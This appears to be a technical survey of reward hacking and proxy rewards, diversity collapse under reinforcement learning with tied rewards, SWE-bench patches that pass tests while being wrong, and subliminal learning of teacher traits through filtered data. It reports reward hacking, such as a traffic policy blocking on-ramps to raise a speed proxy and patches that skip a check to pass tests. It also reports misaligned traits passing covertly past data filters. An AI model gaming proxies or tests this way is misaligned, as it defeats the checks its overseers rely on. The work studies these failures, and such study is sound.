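Even in the safe cases, the guarantee covers only increases in the proxy reward. If the kitchen is worth 2, a robot that switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic keeps its proxy reward of 1 but loses half its true reward. Training can make this switch even when the proxy meets the definition of unhackable.

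### Why mixing policies undoes harmless ties

The table assumes that the robot always cleans the same rooms. If the robot can choose at random instead, the proxy that was safe in the table when the kitchen was worth 2 becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days and nothing on the others gets an expected proxy reward of $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ and an expected true reward of $0.6 \times 2.5 = 1.5$. Switching from the first behaviour to the second therefore raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward.

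This can be done with any tie that hides a real difference. Let $x$ and $y$ have the same proxy reward, but let $x$ have the higher true reward. Take a policy $z$ with more proxy reward than either, and follow $z$ with a tiny probability and $y$ the rest of the time. The mixture's proxy reward is slightly above that of $x$, but its true reward is still close to that of $y$, and therefore below that of $x$. (If $x$ and $y$ already have the highest proxy reward, mix a little of a worse policy into $x$ to get the same reversal.)

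The argument also works with the two rewards swapped, so unhackable rewards must have exactly the same ties and therefore rank all policies in the same order, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues prove this for all stochastic policies, though the proof needs more geometry for those that draw a fresh random action at every step. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

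For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, the result is weaker. As long as the policies don't all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently and isn't constant. But there may be few such proxies. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. For each ranking that a reward can produce with no ties, only one pair of policies can be made to tie without making all four tie.

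Language models sample their words, so the theorem about stochastic policies is more relevant. It implies that a reward for a narrow task can't be an unhackable proxy for everything its designers care about. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validate it before deployment.

### Is this definition too strict?

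Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too broad. It counts any two policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to reach them, so a proxy can be hackable even if training never leads to hacking. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but the robot is not realistically going to do this while learning to wash dishes.

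*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to how people choose proxies. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that gets less true reward than the base policy.

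In their traffic simulation, the true reward is based on commute time and the proxy on average speed. When cars drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed alone learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.3 thousand under the base policy to −57.4 thousand.

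The new definition allows a guarantee that depends on how far the policy moves. If $r$ is the correlation, $\pi_0$ the base policy, and each $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy, then

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

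Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy changes the frequencies of situations and actions. If each becomes 20% more or less frequent, $\chi^2$ is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the new policy also ties with the base policy on the proxy, and the correlation is 0.8, the true reward can have fallen by at most $0.6 \times 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.15$ standard deviations. So a tie on an imperfect proxy gives some information about the true reward, as long as the policy hasn't moved far.

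Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty based on $\chi^2$ from the proxy reward during training. In the traffic simulation, this raised the true reward to about −1,200, better than the base policy. In a test with a language model, they used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The true reward was 16.4 before training, 9.2 after training without a penalty, and 16.9 with the $\chi^2$ penalty. The usual penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policies' choices of action, gave 16.8. The results with a penalty are for the best penalty strength tried, and a developer who can't measure the true reward would have to estimate that strength.

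Penalising changes in actions isn't always enough to prevent harmful outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

### Every mixture of right answers earns the same reward

Apart from the risk of lowering the true reward, there is the case where outputs have exactly the same reward. If a checker gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, the expected reward is the probability of a right answer. A model that always gives the same right answer gets 1, and so does a model that divides its probability among a hundred right answers in any proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes expected reward as completely flat over all such policies.

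Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, without a term rewarding randomness, at least one optimal policy puts all its probability on one answer. They state the stronger result that every optimal policy does, but a policy that alternates between two right answers is also optimal. Their experiments do show models becoming more concentrated. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, the model's average confidence in its answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident.

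The explanation lies in the route that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy with one adjustable number for each possible output. If training follows the gradient of expected reward, the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two outputs change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

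where $a_i$ is the reward for output $i$ minus the current average reward. Let $P$ be the total probability of a right answer. If $i$ and $j$ are both right, then $a_i = a_j = 1 - P$, and the right-hand side is $(p_i - p_j)(1 - P)$. This is positive whenever $i$ is already more likely than $j$, so the more common right answer gains on the rarer one even though they earn the same reward.

GRPO can also reinforce one correct method more than another, even when the reward scores them equally. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, three are right by method A, one is right by method B and four are wrong. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1, so method A is reinforced three times and method B once.

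Dymetman has an example with five possible outputs. The first three are right and have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The other two are wrong and have 0.25 each. Applying the equation to these numbers shows how the right answers are divided as training proceeds:

| Probability of a right answer | Share of output 1 | Share of output 2 | Share of output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 20% | 44% | 36% |
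| 90% | 11% | 57% | 32% |
| 99% | 4% | 79% | 17% |

Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse onto one output inevitable. But when rewards are exactly equal, the collapse is slow, because the factor $1 - P$ shrinks as wrong answers disappear. A developer who stops training when 90% of answers are correct keeps much more variety than one who continues to 99%.

One answer may start with an advantage that has nothing to do with its quality. In a grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, two goals had the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO found both goals early in training but ended up going to the goal with 35 paths almost every time. For a language model, the advantage might be that one solution can be worded in more ways than another.

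### A penalty that keeps the original odds

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With reward $r(y)$ for output $y$, reference policy $\pi_0$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the aim is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

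$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy.

In the five-output example, a $\beta$ of 0.45 gives 90% right answers, with the three right outputs still in the ratio 10 : 22 : 18. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the wrong outputs disappear and the right ones approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because we would get it by sampling from the original model and discarding every wrong answer. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on how often the original model is right. Reaching 90% takes a $\beta$ of 0.45 for a model that starts at 50%, but 0.23 for one that starts at 10%.

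Training that keeps the original odds between rewarded behaviours also keeps the faulty behaviours among them. Suppose a model reduces 16/64 by a sound method in 30% of its attempts, by striking out the 6s in 15%, and by reciting a memorised result in 5%, and gets the other half wrong. A final-answer checker gives all three methods the same reward, so the filtered model uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Even ideal training therefore makes the model strike out the 6s twice as often as before.

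The protection also applies only to exact ties. If one right answer earns 0.1 more than another and $\beta$ is 0.01, the solution multiplies its relative odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, a 2026 paper on strategy collapse, shows that a penalty using the KL divergence in the other direction doesn't prevent this either. That penalty grows when the new policy gives too little probability to outputs the reference policy would produce. But with the same $\beta$ and reward advantage, a strategy that began with half the probability still ends up with at least 95%.

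### Why limited models concentrate on a few outputs

The ideal solution assumes that the model can represent any distribution over outputs, but a real language model writes one token at a time with limited parameters. It can easily learn to repeat one right answer by making each of that answer's tokens likely. To match the filtered model, it has to get the proportions right at every point where right answers diverge, and for some checkers this is provably impossible.

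Dymetman argues that if training cannot reach the filtered model, a weak penalty pushes training towards a few memorised answers. He compares four policies for the five outputs. The table gives the training objective (expected reward minus the penalty) for three penalty strengths.

| Policy | Probabilities of the right outputs | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
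| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Close copy, 93% right | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided, 98% right | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| Always output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

The filtered model ranks first in every column. If the model being trained can't represent it, the close copy ranks first at a penalty of 0.1, the lopsided policy at 0.05, and the policy that always gives the same answer at 0.01. With a weak penalty, a few extra points of accuracy outweigh any loss of variety.

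He also trained a tiny model in which this happens. It writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the checker accepts the nine of 27 possible sequences whose first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no direct access to the first symbol when it writes the last. It can still make them match by repeating one symbol. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about 49% to the six accepted sequences that aren't repetitions.

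This model could have represented a more varied policy, but a less accurate one. The policy that best covered the filtered model's outputs was right only 39% of the time, hardly better than the 35% at the start. A version that could represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed when the penalty was weak, so limited memory does not fully explain the collapse. In that case, the path that gradient ascent took kept the model from reaching the ideal solution. Dymetman presents his account as a qualitative prediction about language models rather than a theorem.

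### Groups that give no signal

When every answer in a GRPO group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the reward provides no training signal. *ExTra* (2026) points out that only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on that group.

The rewards in a group are identical when all the answers are right or all are wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of eight answers has identical rewards with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is less than 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 43% when it is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.99. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on problems the model solves only some of the time.

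Answers can differ even when the reward gives no signal to separate them. Eight failed attempts may include one that went wrong in the last line and seven that were wrong from the start. *TRCA* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, scores individual steps as well as the final outcome, so the model can still learn from failed attempts.

Other methods leave the ties unbroken and try to reduce the computation wasted on them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that DAPO discards uniform groups and replaces them with new prompts, but only after generating the answers. GRESO skips prompts that it predicts will give uniform groups. RL-ZVP, one of the methods surveyed in *EP-GRPO* (2026), instead builds a signal for uniform groups from how uncertain the model was about each token. This breaks the tie by a standard that the checker does not measure, so that standard needs its own justification.

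Ties are common when an AI judge supplies the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge decided whether each answer met each item on a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Within groups of eight answers to the same question, 26% to 38% of pairs had identical rewards, and in 3% to 8% of groups all the answers had the same reward. In one set-up where a weaker judge assessed all the criteria in a single call, these figures rose to 64% of pairs and 34% of groups.

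Letting the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of answering true or false, reduced tied pairs in all eight set-ups. Models trained on these ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight with the stronger judge. Yet the stronger judge's ratings agreed less with a panel of larger models than its true-or-false verdicts did. The finer rewards seem to have helped despite being less accurate, though many gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

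A high rate of ties doesn't always lower test scores. When the stronger judge gave verdicts on medical answers without writing a critique, tied pairs for one model rose from 35% to 69% and uniform groups from 6% to 39%. The model trained on these rewards did as well as before on both medical tests (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321). Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether its answers became less varied.

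### How much variety do models lose?

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, measured this directly in mathematics by training models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using six methods that rewarded only the final answer. They then sorted the correct answers with valid reasoning by solution strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the strategies' shares. Two equally common strategies give an effective number of 2. If one grows to two-thirds of the answers, the effective number falls to 1.89, about 94% of what it was.

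Every trained model for which Yu and colleagues report a result lost some variety. The smaller models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of their effective number of strategies, and the larger ones kept between 85.9% and 96.2%. With GRPO, the smaller model kept 94.2% and the larger one 89.6%. These losses are much smaller than the collapse of Dymetman's tiny model. However, the training was fairly short, at one pass through 8,000 problems, and they ran each method only once, on one family of models.

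Whether the loss of variety matters depends on how many attempts the user makes. On MATH-500, GRPO raised the larger model's single-answer accuracy from 36.0% to 71.8%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly, from 94.8% to 93.0%. That share fell to 89.6% with GTPO, the method that lost the most variety. Across methods, models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, but with only five or six methods at each model size, this is weak evidence that variety was the cause.

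### Choosing how to break ties

If common answers gain because they appear more often, one remedy is to reward each of them less. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group. In the group of eight with three right answers by method A and one by method B, each A answer would receive $1/(3/8) = 2.67$ and the single B answer would receive 8, so the two methods would receive the same total. Their analysis shows that dividing rewards this way makes equal shares stable when the rewards before the division are equal.

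They tested the change on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many right answers that can all be listed. All methods included a penalty for diverging from the original model. The table shows what share of the right answers each trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Working out causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
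| Finding logical rules for genetic data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These large gains show that the usual penalty had not been enough to preserve variety. But the method needs a way to decide when two answers count as the same outcome, and enough samples to estimate how often each outcome occurs. With groups of four, it found only 17.6% of the causal graphs, hardly more than ordinary GRPO. It also promotes any rare answer the checker accepts, including those accepted for the wrong reasons.

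Another remedy is to store correct answers found during training and keep training on them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares this replay with the KL penalty on a small model. The penalty keeps a model close to its original state, so it works well only if the original model was a good starting point. On the PantryPlan task, where the original model's answers were already varied, the strongest penalty beat replay on both a diversity score (0.93 against 0.56) and the rate of success within eight attempts (83% against 80%). On the MathIR task, the same penalty again gave more diversity (0.10 against 0.04), but its success rate was only 21%, compared with 82% for replay.

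When a developer gives tied answers the same reward, the choice of training method still affects how often the model gives each one. Suppose again that a model begins with 30% sound answers, 15% that strike out the 6s, 5% memorised and 50% wrong, and that each kind is a single output. Under Sinha and colleagues' equation for plain expected reward, by the time 90% of the model's answers are right, about 74% of the right answers come from the sound method and 20% from striking out the 6s. In the ideal solution with a KL penalty, those shares are 60% and 30%. Dividing rewards by frequency moves the three methods towards a third each. If striking out the 6s had been the most common method at the start, plain training would have favoured it instead, even with the same checker and rewards.

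## Are outputs that pass the same check interchangeable in later use?

People often check a model's output for one purpose and then use it for another. A developer may ship a patch that passed some tests, or train a new model on text that passed a content filter. All outputs that pass a check get the same result, but the later use may depend on differences that the check didn't measure.

### Patches that pass the tests

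SWE-bench is a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A coding tool gets a description of a problem (an "issue") and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The issue counts as solved if the patched code passes certain tests written by the project's developers. Every passing patch therefore gets the same score as the reference patch, which the developers wrote.

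*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches that three coding tools wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had screened for quality. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) broke something. Counting these as failures lowers the tools' success rates by 4.5 percentage points on average.

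To find differences that the existing tests miss, they built PatchDiff, which writes tests that separate a passing patch from the reference patch:

1. It traces how the developers' tests reach the modified code, and picks up to ten functions along the way.
2. For each function, it shows a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
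3. It runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found separating tests for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that the developers' full set of tests had not caught. One such test proves that two patches are not contextually equivalent, but the other 617 patches could still have differences that PatchDiff missed. PatchDiff used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a stronger model might well have found separating tests for more of them.

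One of the patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error when creating a point with real coordinates, wrongly reporting that they were imaginary. The reference patch corrects the test for imaginary numbers. The tool's patch skips that test whenever evaluation is off, which removes the error but also lets SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. Only PatchDiff's tests, not the benchmark's, included such a point.

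### Different or wrong?

A patch can differ from the reference without being wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | The SymPy patch |
| Correct | 4 | The separating test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour |
| Undecided | 51 | When a program reloads a saved figure, the tool's patch leaves the figure's canvas empty, while the reference patch keeps it accessible |

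Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else, and six fixed it only in part. The 51 undecided cases are mostly undecided because the issues are unclear about which behaviour the users wanted. A program that never uses a reloaded figure's canvas works with either patch, so the two are interchangeable for that program, whatever the developers intended.

If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, and the success rates are about 6 points too high. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions that this extrapolation depends on the study's sampling assumptions. The 11% figure also counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. More inspection would not narrow this range much as long as the requirements are missing.

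A patch can also pass the tests without being good enough to adopt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three of the projects whether they would merge AI-written patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers reviewed 296 patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that they would reject roughly half of the patches that passed, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. METR doesn't read the result as a basic limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after feedback.

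### Can current models write the missing tests?

Separating tests are useful only if they fail the wrong patches and pass the right ones. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 619 programming tasks with 82,579 patches, about a third of them correct. AI agents wrote tests for each task, and the researchers ran them on the faulty program, the reference patch and all the other patches. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which an agent's tests made no mistakes.

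| Agent's model | Fails the faulty program, passes the reference | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The figures in the last column are less bad than they look. A task has 133 patches on average, so if each verdict were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only 7% of tasks would have no mistakes. Lu and colleagues had also removed the easiest tasks. The figures in the column before it are more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests made mistakes on the fewest tasks, but they rejected half of the correct patches.

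"Correct" here means that a patch passes the benchmark's official tests, which can be wrong. In one task, a web server failed to start if its settings listed several default addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but the agent's tests didn't. The agent's tests also required an error for an empty list, which the official tests don't require. The issue mentions neither point. Some disagreements that count as mistakes may therefore be like Wang and colleagues' undecided cases.

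Models can get better at writing tests that separate right patches from wrong ones. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on examples of test-writing, selected by how well the resulting tests sorted the patches. The share of tasks with no sorting mistakes rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.5% to 71.8%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

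Developers often train one language model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. They may first filter out anything they don't want the student to learn. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, who instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate number sequences. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Code and worked mathematics also transmitted traits. So did number sequences from a teacher trained to be broadly misaligned, meaning that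 it behaved harmfully in many situations, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that AI judges couldn't detect the trait in the data, and neither could a model that had the data in its prompt.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the effect less mysterious. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, state it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about. A simplified argument shows why. Let the student have weights $\theta$ and the teacher $\theta + \varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the change that gave the teacher its trait and $\varepsilon$ is small. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how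 the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about $\varepsilon J d$. If training minimises half the squared difference, a step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta\varepsilon J^{\top} J d$. The component of this change in the direction $d$ is proportional to

$$d^{\top} J^{\top} J d = \lVert J d \rVert^2,$$

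which is never negative. The prompts affect how far the student moves towards the teacher, but they can't make it move away.

The argument applies only if both models start from the same weights, because otherwise they would not share $J$. It doesn't show how large the effect is after many steps, or which behaviours change. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, where teacher and student had the same weights and only the teacher's instructions differed.

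### Faithful paraphrases

Number sequences are unusual training data. Gisler and colleagues tested whether traits also pass through ordinary sentences whose meaning is fixed in advance. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved a particular animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences as faithfully as possible. Some sets of sentences were unrelated to animals, while others were hostile to the teacher's favourite animal, for example calling dolphins vicious bullies.

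An AI judge rated each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded everything at or below 0.95. They also removed refusals, comments on the task and, for the unrelated sentences, any words associated with the animal. In the sets they rechecked, a second judge rejected about 1–2% of what remained. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. The table shows how much more often the student chose the teacher's favourite than did a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no such instruction.

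| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | not tested |

After training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the hostile sentences, the student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training. This difference is not significant, so training on text about dolphins didn't in itself increase the student's preference for them, but the hostile content didn't reduce it either. That content evidently had little effect on the student's preferences, so it isn't very surprising that it failed to cancel the teacher's influence. Training on strongly expressed opinions might do so.

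No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning may have survived. Among the accepted dolphin paraphrases, the researchers found seven that softened or reversed the hostility, or 0.3% of those they rechecked. That is probably too few to explain an 18-point change. Still, the strong results come from two animals and one model.

### Does the student have to be a copy of the teacher?

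The evidence is much stronger when the two models share a starting point. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in words, and it reached 97.6% accuracy. A copy of the original model, trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, improved at counting letters by 16.8 points, and by 32.5 points in a variant that trained only the models' attention layers. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

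Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between different models by running thousands of trials, mostly on models with only 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 points among those runs. When they had different initial weights and saw their pretraining data in different orders, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Between the Pythia and OLMo model families, they were 14% and 2.5 points. A few runs with different models had large gains, up to 61 points, though the largest often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

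Transfer between different models was more consistent, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs, when students learned from the teacher's full set of next-word probabilities instead of its sampled text. But those probabilities include the probability of the animal's name, so this is a less strict test of whether unrelated data can carry a trait. In one pair of models of different sizes, transfer almost disappeared when the researchers excluded the animal names from training.

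Traits can also pass from one model to another through ordinary answers to instructions, which is called phantom transfer. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain that these answers keep subtle traces of the transferred preference, which people and AI judges can often find by reading the answers. Phantom transfer therefore happens partly because the filter misses these traces, and a better filter could catch them.

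### What carries the trait?

An early explanation for this transfer was that a model's preference for owls makes particular numbers more likely because of accidental links between words inside the model. Schrodi and colleagues then found that traits still transfer when those numbers are missing from the data. They traced most of the signal to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next words. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that ignoring these positions in training mostly removes the transfer. These findings locate most of the signal but don't explain how training on numbers gives a model a preference for owls.

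Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers learns a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer, and undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the new preference. The theory also helps predict which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals, four had steering vectors that didn't change the model's preferences when added directly, and none of the four transferred.

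Hadley and Gultepe argue that a model's liking for an animal affects the numbers it writes because of meaningless noise in its weights, which a copy of the model shares. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. If the link depended on real associations, such as cats having nine lives, this should have weakened the transfer of the preference. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

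Hadley and Gultepe's results partly conflict with the steering-vector account. They found no sign of the animal's steering vector in students whose teachers had been given an instruction. The two teams may have been looking for different things, since Blank and colleagues computed the vector from the effect of the instruction, while Hadley and Gultepe computed it from prompts asking about the animal. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on the numbers from such teachers, so the difference in method may not fully explain the conflict.

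Blank and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning requires low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change, and an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Later work contradicts both claims. Feng and colleagues obtained strong transfer without LoRA, and also with plain gradient descent, when they used enough different examples. Tang, Anand and Paulo found transfer in a small model with neither LoRA nor such an optimiser.

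Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern to regularisation, meaning anything that limits how freely a model can fit its training data. A model with enough freedom can memorise thousands of number sequences, but a restricted model has to fit them in a simpler way, which may be to adopt a general preference for cats. When students were trained on the same 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, an unrestricted student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one trained with the most restrictive form of LoRA. Penalising large weight changes also strengthened the effect, as did adding more data. With 500,000 sequences, even the unrestricted student acquired the preference.

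These accounts mostly concern different stages of the process, so they are more compatible than their titles suggest. It remains unclear where to look for the signal in a given dataset. When Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones of the same overall frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer survived in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. So how often each number appears carries much of the trait in some models, while in others most of it depends on how the numbers are arranged.

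### One check, two uses

A test suite is an adequate check for someone who needs only the tested behaviour, and a check of meaning is adequate for someone who only wants to read the paraphrases, so the substitution condition holds for those uses. It can fail when another developer builds on the patch or another model trains on the paraphrases, because these uses depend on properties that neither check covers.

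The two cases need different remedies, though. Anyone who runs the faulty SymPy patch on the right input can see its fault. But a dolphin-loving teacher and a neutral one might write exactly the same paraphrase of a sentence about software, and inspecting that paraphrase could not reveal which teacher wrote it. The teachers differ in how often they choose each wording, which shows up only across many paraphrases and may matter only to certain students.

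### Adding separating tests

For code, the obvious remedy is to add tests that separate wrong patches from right ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who find such tests submit them to the benchmark, so that it catches similar mistakes in future. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests before such mistakes turn up. It first writes tests for code that a patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then creates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes tests that reject them.

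Adding tests can also do harm, because a test may require a detail that the task does not. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, and reports that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. The benchmark was therefore rejecting some correct patches as well as accepting some wrong ones. A test that one patch passes and another fails shows only that the two differ. Before adding it to the suite, someone has to decide which behaviour is right, and if the issue leaves this open, the suite should accept both.

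For training data, the closest equivalent is to train a student on the data and test the student. The trial has to resemble the real training run. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of synthetic data consider how developers will use the data. An auditor who trained the unrestricted student on the 25,800 sequences from their experiment would have found almost nothing, but a developer who then trained with LoRA on the same sequences could have got a model that names cats 87% of the time.

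Testing a student also finds only the traits that someone thinks to test for. Egan and colleagues' method for finding unknown traits is to train separate copies of the student on several datasets, each from the same teacher but for a different task. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes from learning each task should vary. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to $S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$.

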